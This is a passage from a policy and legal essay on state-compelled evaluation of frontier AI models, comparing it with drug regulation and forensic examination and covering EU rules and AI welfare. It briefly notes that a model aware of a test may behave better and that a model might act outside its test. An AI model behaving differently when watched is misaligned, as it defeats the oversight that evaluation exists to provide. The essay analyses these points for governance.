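Some harm is also irreversible, which is a good reason to accept some false alarms. A developer can still release a safe model after an unnecessary delay, but nobody can bring back the victims of an epidemic. Taken too far, though, this reasoning could justify any restriction, because someone can always imagine a disaster so large that even a tiny chance of it would outweigh the restriction's drawbacks. Mill had a similar worry about preventive power. A state that wants to compel an evaluation should therefore be able to describe how the disaster could happen and give some evidence that models are approaching the necessary abilities.

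### The cost of delay in medicine

Economists have studied the harm caused by delay most closely in medicine. From 1938, American drug companies had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a limited time to object. Congress made the law stricter in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Companies then also had to prove that a drug worked and wait for the FDA to approve it.

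In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 amendments had done more harm than good. He used data from the years before the amendments to predict how many new drugs companies would otherwise have introduced. The number introduced fell from more than 40 a year to about 16, and he attributed the fall to the new rules. He found little evidence that they had kept many ineffective drugs off the market, judging partly by whether doctors continued to prescribe a drug. He concluded that the amendments cost consumers as much as a tax of 5% to 10% on their drug purchases.

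Other economists thought regulation explained only part of the fall. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had not adopted the same rules. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Companies may have been running out of easy discoveries in both countries.

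FDA officials replied that the number of important new drugs had stayed fairly steady. If so, a simple count of new drugs exaggerates what patients lost.

The 1962 amendments also led to a review of drugs already on sale. By 1984, it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of them for years, so their prescriptions were a poor guide to whether a drug worked. These findings suggest that Peltzman underestimated what patients gained from requiring proof that drugs work. They do not directly contradict his result, because he looked at new active ingredients, while the review also covered many combinations of older ones.

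The thalidomide case supports only some of the rules. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the drug off the American market under the 1938 law by repeatedly asking for more evidence of safety. Her decision is a good argument for examining products before sale, but it does not show that the FDA needed the powers it gained in 1962.

In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA had to work to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster approvals saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. Together, the studies suggest that hiring enough reviewers is better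 than making too few of them hurry.

The right balance also depends on the disease. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how high a risk regulators should accept of approving an ineffective drug. The usual limit is 2.5%, but they found it should be more than 20% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments, and below 2% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. An AI law could likewise require more evidence to delay a model with large benefits and modest risks than to delay one that might help cause an epidemic.

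Some differences between drugs and AI make compulsion easier to justify for AI. A patient who takes a risky drug usually also receives the benefit and can refuse it, whereas a dangerous model may harm people who have never used it. Drug trials take years, while SecureBio's evaluation took less than three weeks. A delay of a few weeks still matters when developers are only months apart, but it does much less harm than going without a useful medicine for years.

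Drug trials measure what happens to real patients, whereas AI evaluations mostly use simulations and question sets, so officials would be acting on weaker evidence. People harmed by a delayed release are also as hard to identify as wrongly detained patients, so AI regulators could become too cautious, especially if they, rather than the developer, had to approve every release.

### Who wants compulsion, and who objects?

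Amodei's proposals of November 30 go well beyond a single test before release. According to HotAir, they would require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, which Amodei compares to bank supervision. A federal agency could block a model that had become too capable for its safeguards, even if it posed no imminent danger. Lotz reports that Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could usually adopt stricter rules.

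Anthropic is already trying a weaker version of one of his rules. It plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, while the law he proposes would require 60 to 90 days. The shorter wait may reflect the disadvantage of going first, but it means Anthropic has not yet tested the rule it recommends for everyone.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the essay "very good" and agreed with many of its ideas, but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would do little of what it recommends. He suggested writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. This would be a fair test of the company's sincerity, although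 the proposals could be right even if Anthropic failed it.

Advocates of mandatory audits want an outside check on every frontier developer, whether or not the government can block a release. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they behave as they do. This is a reason to give examiners deeper access now, but it could also mean that audits will become less reliable as they become more important.

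Supporters of a ban think that testing cannot make the most powerful systems safe. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would also pause advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. Perrigo (2026) notes in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that British lawmakers want a ban too. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should not wait for "another warning shot". A new campaign group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development and models itself on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

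In terms of the formula, supporters of a ban believe that *H* is enormous and that *d* is close to zero for the dangers that matter most. If they are right, evaluation is not suited to its aim, and the state needs something stronger. But a ban is much harsher, since it gives up the technology's benefits along with its risks. It would also still require compelled examinations, because officials would have to find out which models were powerful enough to be illegal.

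Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Some critics think his plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up, according to InfoCom. This is a serious objection to a law that delays every model for months. It is a weaker objection to a few weeks of testing that developers can do while they prepare for release, especially if most of them would have agreed to it anyway.

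Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, worries more about the officials. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays his complaint that Amodei writes pages about making AI behave well but nothing about the regulators who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules, since only they can afford enough lawyers. His objection applies even if a catastrophe is likely enough to justify compulsion, because an official with the power to block a model could use that power to punish a critic or favour a friend. A law with proportionate aims and costs could still be unjustified if nothing prevented such abuse.

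## What protections should the examined party have?

Courts developed the protections of forensic psychiatry for people whom the state could confine or execute. An AI developer has much less to lose, because a company can't be imprisoned and has no mind for an examiner to probe. If an examiner wrongly calls its model dangerous, the company loses sales and perhaps its lead over a rival, whereas Edward McNeil was confined for six years.

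A developer also chose its trade and profits from releasing a model. It often knows more about the model than its examiner does, because it built the model and has watched it for months, and it can prepare the model for the test. But examiners, unlike psychiatrists, can copy what they examine, so they can repeat a test from the same starting point and let a second team check the result.

Refusal also has different consequences for prisoners and developers. A prisoner who stays silent remains in state custody, whereas a developer that refuses an evaluation keeps the model and can use or sell it unless the law forbids that.

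In both forensic assessment and mandatory AI evaluation, an examiner backed by the state uses uncertain methods to predict a rare event, and officials can punish a refusal. Some forensic safeguards exist out of respect for the person, such as the principle that people should not have to help the state execute them, and a company cannot claim those. Others keep the examination accurate or stop officials from using it for another purpose. A developer can reasonably ask for these, because the public also loses when an examination is wrong or serves a hidden purpose.

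### Can a company stay silent?

An American developer cannot refuse an evaluation by arguing that the results might incriminate it. According to Justia's summary of *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court held that a corporation is a "creature of the State" and has no constitutional right to withhold its books.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to a very small business in *Braswell v. United States* (1988). Randy Braswell was the president of two companies whose only other directors were his wife and mother, neither of whom had any authority over the business. A grand jury demanded the companies' records, and Braswell objected that handing them over would incriminate him personally. The Court ruled five to four that he had to produce them. If he had run the business in his own name, he could at least have tried to claim the privilege against self-incrimination.

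The Court gave Braswell one protection. Prosecutors could use the records, but they could not cite against him the fact that he had handed them over. Employees also keep their own right not to answer incriminating questions. An AI company would therefore probably have to surrender its test results and internal messages, while an engineer who feared prosecution could decline to explain them. This could matter under the FRONTIER Act, which would make it a crime to wilfully defy an order to stop a model.

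### When can inspectors come in?

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, gives companies more help. It covers business premises as well as homes, but less strictly.

In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard that had turned up stolen vehicles, because the owner of a "closely regulated" business can expect less privacy. The Court set three conditions for such inspections: the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the trade, inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work, and the law must provide an adequate substitute for a warrant. New York's law met the third condition by telling owners to expect inspections and by limiting the time, place and scope of those inspections.

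Los Angeles once let any police officer demand to see a hotel's guest register, and an owner who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down this rule by a 5–4 vote because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. The majority feared that officers could use inspections as a pretext for harassment. Even an owner whose hotel had passed ten searches a day for three months would have risked the same penalty by refusing the next one.

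The remedy was modest. Officers could issue an administrative subpoena, a simple written demand, without any evidence of wrongdoing. The demand would be reviewed only if the owner objected, and officers who suspected tampering could guard the register in the meantime.

A law that immediately fined an AI developer for refusing an examiner would be open to the same challenge. The law would be much safer if the developer could first take its objection to a judge. Meanwhile, a court could order the company to preserve the model and keep it off the market, which would serve the same purpose as guarding the register.

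The government might reply that frontier AI is closely regulated, so the weaker standard applies. The Supreme Court has recognised only four such industries, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, lists as alcohol distribution, gun sales, mining and automobile junkyards. *Patel* excluded hotels partly because they pose no comparable "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". The government could show such a risk more easily for frontier AI than for hotels, but it would have more trouble showing a history of regulation. Junkyards qualified despite fairly recent rules because they were a new branch of a trade that New York had long regulated, whereas AI has no obvious older trade of this kind.

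Lower courts disagree about how far the exception reaches. Several federal appeals courts have applied it to inspections under food and drug law, according to Open Casebook. In *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), the Tenth Circuit sent a case about a Kansas kennel back to the trial court to determine whether the business was closely regulated. In *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Wheely USA Inc. v. New York*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that a federal trial court took an "improperly broad approach" to the exception. As a business lobby, the Chamber would be expected to favour a narrow reading, but the legal scholar Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, also thinks *Patel* appears to restrict the earlier case law on closely regulated industries.

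Courts have applied *Patel* to a state's demand for a company's files. Texas law let the attorney general demand immediate access to a company's records, and a trial court blocked him from enforcing such demands against a company called Spirit. The Fifth Circuit (2025) agreed that the trial court's reasoning was correct when it ruled, because the law gave Spirit no opportunity for review.

No court appears to have decided whether frontier AI is a closely regulated industry, or whether testing a model counts as a search of the company. These questions would matter less under a licensing law, because a developer that kept officials out could not lawfully release its model. The Fourth Amendment would protect a developer most when the law punishes refusal or sends examiners inside the company.

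### Forced disclosure and free speech

A developer might also object that a compulsory report is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising, provided the burden was not excessive. Courts have been stricter when the government makes a company adopt a judgement. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that the government could not make companies say publicly that their products were not "conflict free". In 2024, another blocked California from requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and extremism.

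On this reasoning, a state could more easily require a developer to publish a model's score on a virology test than require it to declare the model unsafe. The examiner could publish that conclusion in its own name. Illinois's audit law looks fairly safe by this standard. Akerman, a law firm, compares it to securities law because it requires transparency without letting the state decide which models or outputs are good or bad.

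Another objection to a power to block releases is that it would be a prior restraint, meaning the government would be stopping speech before it happens. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect a licensing system for models to survive this challenge. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights, and that courts would treat licensing as an administrative restraint with procedural safeguards. They are less confident about a ban on publishing AI research, which courts would presume unconstitutional.

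Mark and Scher's conclusion about models rests on little precedent. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged the licence he needed to publish an encryption program, and a federal trial court held that software could be speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court, and Mark and Scher accept that the status of software remains unsettled. Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, so he has a reason to hope that strong regulation is lawful.

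### What European law gives a developer

European companies have a limited right to silence. In 1989, the European Court of Justice ruled on questions the Commission had put to Orkem, a French chemical company, about a suspected cartel. It held that the Commission could make a company supply facts and documents, even if they helped prove it had broken the law, but could not make it give answers that amounted to an admission. Orkem therefore had to say who attended certain meetings, but did not have to answer questions that in effect asked it to confess to fixing prices.

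Individuals have a stronger right to silence than companies. Consob, Italy's financial regulator, fined a man €50,000 for refusing to answer questions about suspected insider dealing. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-481/19* (2021), known as *DB v Consob*, allows a person to stay silent if the answers might establish liability for an offence that carries penalties of a criminal nature. It does not excuse refusing to attend a hearing or using delaying tactics. eucrim's *CJEU delivers landmark judgment on right to silence in administrative punitive proceedings* notes that the Court declined to apply the case law on companies, which gives weaker protection, to individuals.

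The two rules may be hard to keep apart, because a company can speak only through people, and an employee who stays silent to protect himself may also protect his employer. Portolano Cavallo's *The European Court of Justice recognizes the right to silence of individuals* leaves open whether companies could use the ruling to gain stronger protection.

Neither case would give a developer much reason to deny the Commission access to a model, because a test result resembles a document more than a confession. *Orkem* might help the developer if the Commission asked it whether it had failed to reduce a risk. An examiner might also question an AI agent that does much of the developer's work and can describe what its managers knew. That would look more like interviewing an employee than testing a product, and courts have not had to decide how to treat it.

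The EU also has detailed rules on how the European Commission conducts an evaluation. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, said the draft released for consultation in April 2026 would benefit from "significant improvements". The Commission adopted the final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on July 20. It has been in force since August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

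Under these rules, the Commission can demand access to source code, model weights and the computers that run the model. It can ask for everything an employee could see, as long as the access is appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if it finds on first examination that a developer has broken the AI Act, and serious damage to health or safety is likely. These measures include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". This wording might cover a model that the developer has not yet released, even though the Commission's power to evaluate models seems to begin only after release. The AI Act normally gives a developer at least ten working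 days to respond before the Commission takes an adverse measure, but the Commission can skip this step if the matter is too urgent.

An outside warning can also trigger an evaluation. A panel of independent scientists may alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, but the European Commission requires at least a simple majority of the panel to support an alert, so one hostile expert cannot trigger an evaluation alone.

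### Notice of purpose

Texas examined Ernest Smith without telling his lawyers that the examination would assess his dangerousness. Fair notice to an AI developer would mean that the examiner states, before the evaluation, which danger it is looking for, what access it needs and who will see the results.

European law comes close to this. A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, as Mondaq notes, and a decision demanding access must specify the components and conditions. The American voluntary scheme is vaguer. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes a review focused on advanced cyber capabilities and "other national-security concerns", a phrase that could be read very broadly.

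A developer that knows the test questions in advance can train its model to answer them. An examiner should therefore tell the developer which danger it is testing for but keep the questions secret. The examiner also needs freedom to follow up on unexpected results, because some of the most important findings will concern dangers that nobody listed. If the examiner widens its inquiry, a short additional notice to the developer would be enough.

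The company's staff also need notice, because they may come to see an embedded evaluator as a colleague. In the United States, company lawyers already warn employees in internal investigations that they represent the company, not the employee. An embedded evaluator could give a similar warning and repeat it before any interview about who was at fault.

### A use limit

A use limit would let officials use evaluation results to repair, restrict or block a model and to enforce the safety law that required the evaluation. It would bar them from using the results in trade talks or an unrelated prosecution, or to attack another country's computers.

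American inspection law has no general rule of this kind. In *Burger*, the U.S. Supreme Court saw no constitutional problem when an administrative inspection uncovers evidence of other crimes, so Congress would have to write the limit itself. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would instead, as it stands, let state attorneys general opt in to receive verifiers' reports and referrals. This would help states protect their residents, but a report written to guide repairs might reach dozens of attorneys general who could sue the developer, and California's is already suing OpenAI.

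EU law partly limits how authorities may use the information they collect. The AI Act requires them to request only data they strictly need and to delete it when they no longer need it for the original purpose. The July regulation also explicitly limits use, but only by the lawyers and experts who read the Commission's file on a developer's behalf, not by the Commission itself. EU competition law is stricter because officials may use information from an investigation only for the purpose for which they collected it.

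The main risk of these protections is that a guilty company could escape punishment. If nothing revealed in an evaluation could be used against a developer elsewhere, the developer would have a reason to disclose its worst conduct to the examiner to gain immunity. Lawmakers can avoid this by protecting only the evaluation results, so that prosecutors can still prove the same facts with other evidence. They would also need an exception for immediate danger to life.

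Limits on how an evaluation report may be used are hard to enforce against intelligence agencies, because outsiders cannot see what the agencies do with it. Keeping a record of everyone who received the report, and opening that record to an independent inspector, would at least make misuse riskier.

### An expert of its own

Glen Ake needed the state to pay for a psychiatrist because he was poor. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford more experts than any examiner, so developers of their size don't need public money, but they do need a chance to see and answer the evidence.

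Letting a developer's expert respond to the findings would make some evaluations more accurate. The expert could point out, for example, that clearer instructions had prevented most of GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, and an official deciding whether to block the model would need to know that.

In the EU, a developer facing a fine can submit up to 50 pages of observations, with evidence attached. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's whole file, including other companies' secrets, but its own employees see an edited version. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a similar draft of October 2026 for AI systems that the Commission supervises directly, such as those built into the largest platforms.

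A developer cannot see the file until the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, and the Commission may order the developer to turn off logs that would show how examiners used the model. Both rules help keep the tests secret, but they make a faulty test harder to challenge. Examiners could keep complete logs themselves and show them to the developer's outside expert if the result led to a penalty or a ban. Some tests would then become known, and examiners would have to replace them, which takes time and money.

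### A time limit

An AI developer could face a milder version of McNeil's long wait if an examiner kept asking for one more test while the model went out of date.

The White House scheme limits how long the government has early access, and the FRONTIER Act would limit emergency orders. The European rules set a deadline only for the developer. The Commission must say when access has to begin, but the July regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to finish. It also has five years to impose a fine, and each new step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years. The company can still earn money from the model while it remains on sale, so delay would matter much more if evaluation became a condition of release.

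Under a fixed deadline, a developer might withhold access until time runs out, so the clock should run only while the examiner has what it needs. Examiners may also rush, as the US drug regulator seems to have done just before its deadlines. A law could let them extend the period once if they explained what remained untested and why it mattered. After that, officials would have to show evidence of danger or let the release go ahead. Some dangerous models would probably still be released, especially if the government hired too few examiners.

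### Separate roles

AI evaluators often have a dual role, as Alan Stone did with the army sergeant. They advise a developer on how to repair a fault and then judge whether the repair is good enough.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier seeking a licence would have to submit a procedure for "prescribing and assessing implementation of corrective action". The verifier would then have a reason not to notice if its own advice was poor. The bill forbids an auditor and a developer to hold a financial interest in each other, but that would not stop an examiner from favouring its own advice.

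European rules on the independence of outside experts concentrate on commercial ties. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object, but this is a ground for removing the expert only if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert is unsuitable. A developer with a reasonable but inconclusive doubt may therefore have to accept the appointment. The Commission itself investigates, decides the case and imposes any fine, although the EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

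Completely separating the people who examine models from those who fix them would waste scarce knowledge, because the person who found a flaw usually has the best idea of how to fix it. A sensible compromise would let examiners explain a flaw fully but leave the developer to choose the repair, and have a different team test the result. The government could also separate the people who evaluate models for public safety from those who collect intelligence on foreign competitors. That separation would require fewer extra experts because the two jobs need different skills.

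### Review before punishment

*Patel* supports a rule that a developer should be able to challenge a demand before being penalized for refusing it. Large daily fines can undermine this right. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a breach would cost at least $1 million a day, so a developer that spent 90 days in court and lost could owe $90 million. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a state could not set penalties so high that a company would be afraid to test a law in court. The risk of such a fine could deter a smaller company from going to court, though it might not deter a frontier developer.

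The law could suspend the fines while a judge considers a serious objection, provided the developer does not release the model in the meantime. If the suspected danger comes from use inside the company, the judge would also need the power to restrict that use. Otherwise, a developer could use the dispute to gain more time with the model the state wants to examine.

Developers seem to have the least protection against informal pressure and export controls. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of the Trump administration, calls the government's current approach a "de facto AI model licensing system". It accepts that the government should be able to restrict a model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The argument does not depend on the think tank's politics, since a company that this administration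 favours could be out of favour with the next one.

### Trade secrets and secure access

Developers worry that examiners will reveal how their models are built. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, so the government may owe compensation for disclosing it. But Monsanto had a claim only for data it had submitted under a legal guarantee of confidentiality. An AI evaluation law should therefore state from the start what examiners will keep secret.

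Keeping model weights secure matters even more to the public than to the company, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. Careless examiners could therefore enable the misuse they were supposed to prevent. Examiners don't usually need their own copy of the weights, because they can work on the developer's machines.

In the EU, experts must commit to confidentiality, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them. The FRONTIER Act would require a secure way to submit reports and rules for protecting trade secrets. It also provides for standards on justifying redactions, which would make it harder for companies to hide an embarrassing result by calling it confidential.

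The Commission's power to have logs switched off creates a security problem. Logs let a developer study the examiner's tests, but they can also reveal an intruder or a model that has begun to act outside the test. If the developer stops monitoring the session, someone else has to do it. An independent monitor could record the session and alert both sides to a breach without showing the developer the questions.

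Deep access may also expose people who have no part in the dispute. An examiner studying how customers misuse a model may ask for their conversations. Lu argues in *Compute Monitoring* that the government could be conducting an unconstitutional search if it forced cloud companies to hand over the data of their customers, including AI developers. Conversations with a model raise a similar concern. The company's weak claim to silence should not determine how much privacy its customers get, and examiners can often use samples with the names removed.

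### Could the model itself be an examined party?

A developer gives access, but examiners question, deceive and try to provoke the model itself. If a model had interests of its own, some of the comparison with psychiatry would apply more directly to it than to the developer.

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there was a realistic possibility that some AI systems would, in the near future, be conscious or have goals of their own in a morally important sense. They did not claim that any existing system met either condition, but they asked companies to acknowledge the issue, look for evidence and prepare policies. In 2025, Long, Sebo and Toni Sims considered what this would mean for safety work, in which researchers confine, watch, mislead and alter models. It would be wrong to do these things to a person without a very good reason.

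When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it reported that the model was consistently averse to harmful tasks and showed signs of apparent distress when users kept asking for harmful content. It later let the model end a few kinds of extremely abusive conversation. Red-teamers deliberately ask for harmful content for hours, so an evaluation would expose the model to much of what it seemed to avoid. In Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that it is uncertain about the model's moral status and has to balance honesty towards the model against the need to test it in artificial scenarios.

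Meaningful consent would be difficult to get from a model, because its developer has trained it to answer in certain ways and its answer may depend on how the question is phrased. Eleos AI, a research group that interviewed Claude Opus 4 about its welfare, warned against treating such answers as reliable evidence. Asking for consent could also defeat the purpose of a behavioural test, since a model that knows about the test may behave better. A partial solution comes from research on people, where ethics committees sometimes allow a study to mislead participants if they learn the truth afterwards.

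The simplest objection to protecting the model itself is that nobody has shown it has any interests to protect. A system trained on human writing will produce convincing descriptions of distress whether or not it feels anything. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in 2025 that there was no evidence of consciousness in current models and that companies should avoid building systems that merely seem conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness may depend on being alive, in which case better software would not produce it. These arguments do not settle the matter, because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness even in some animals, but they make it reasonable to ask for evidence beyond what a model says about itself.

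Models have already attacked real computer systems, so the evidence that models can harm people is much stronger than the evidence that testing harms models. A model's possible interests should not let it block an evaluation. They could justify precautions that take little effort, such as recording its objections, keeping its weights so that people can reconsider later, and not repeating a distressing scenario thousands of times when a few hundred runs would answer the question.

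The developer should not be able to refuse an evaluation on the model's behalf either, because it would gain from the refusal. Szasz saw this kind of conflict of interest in hospital psychiatrists. If a model ever needed a representative, that person would have to have nothing to gain from the model's release.
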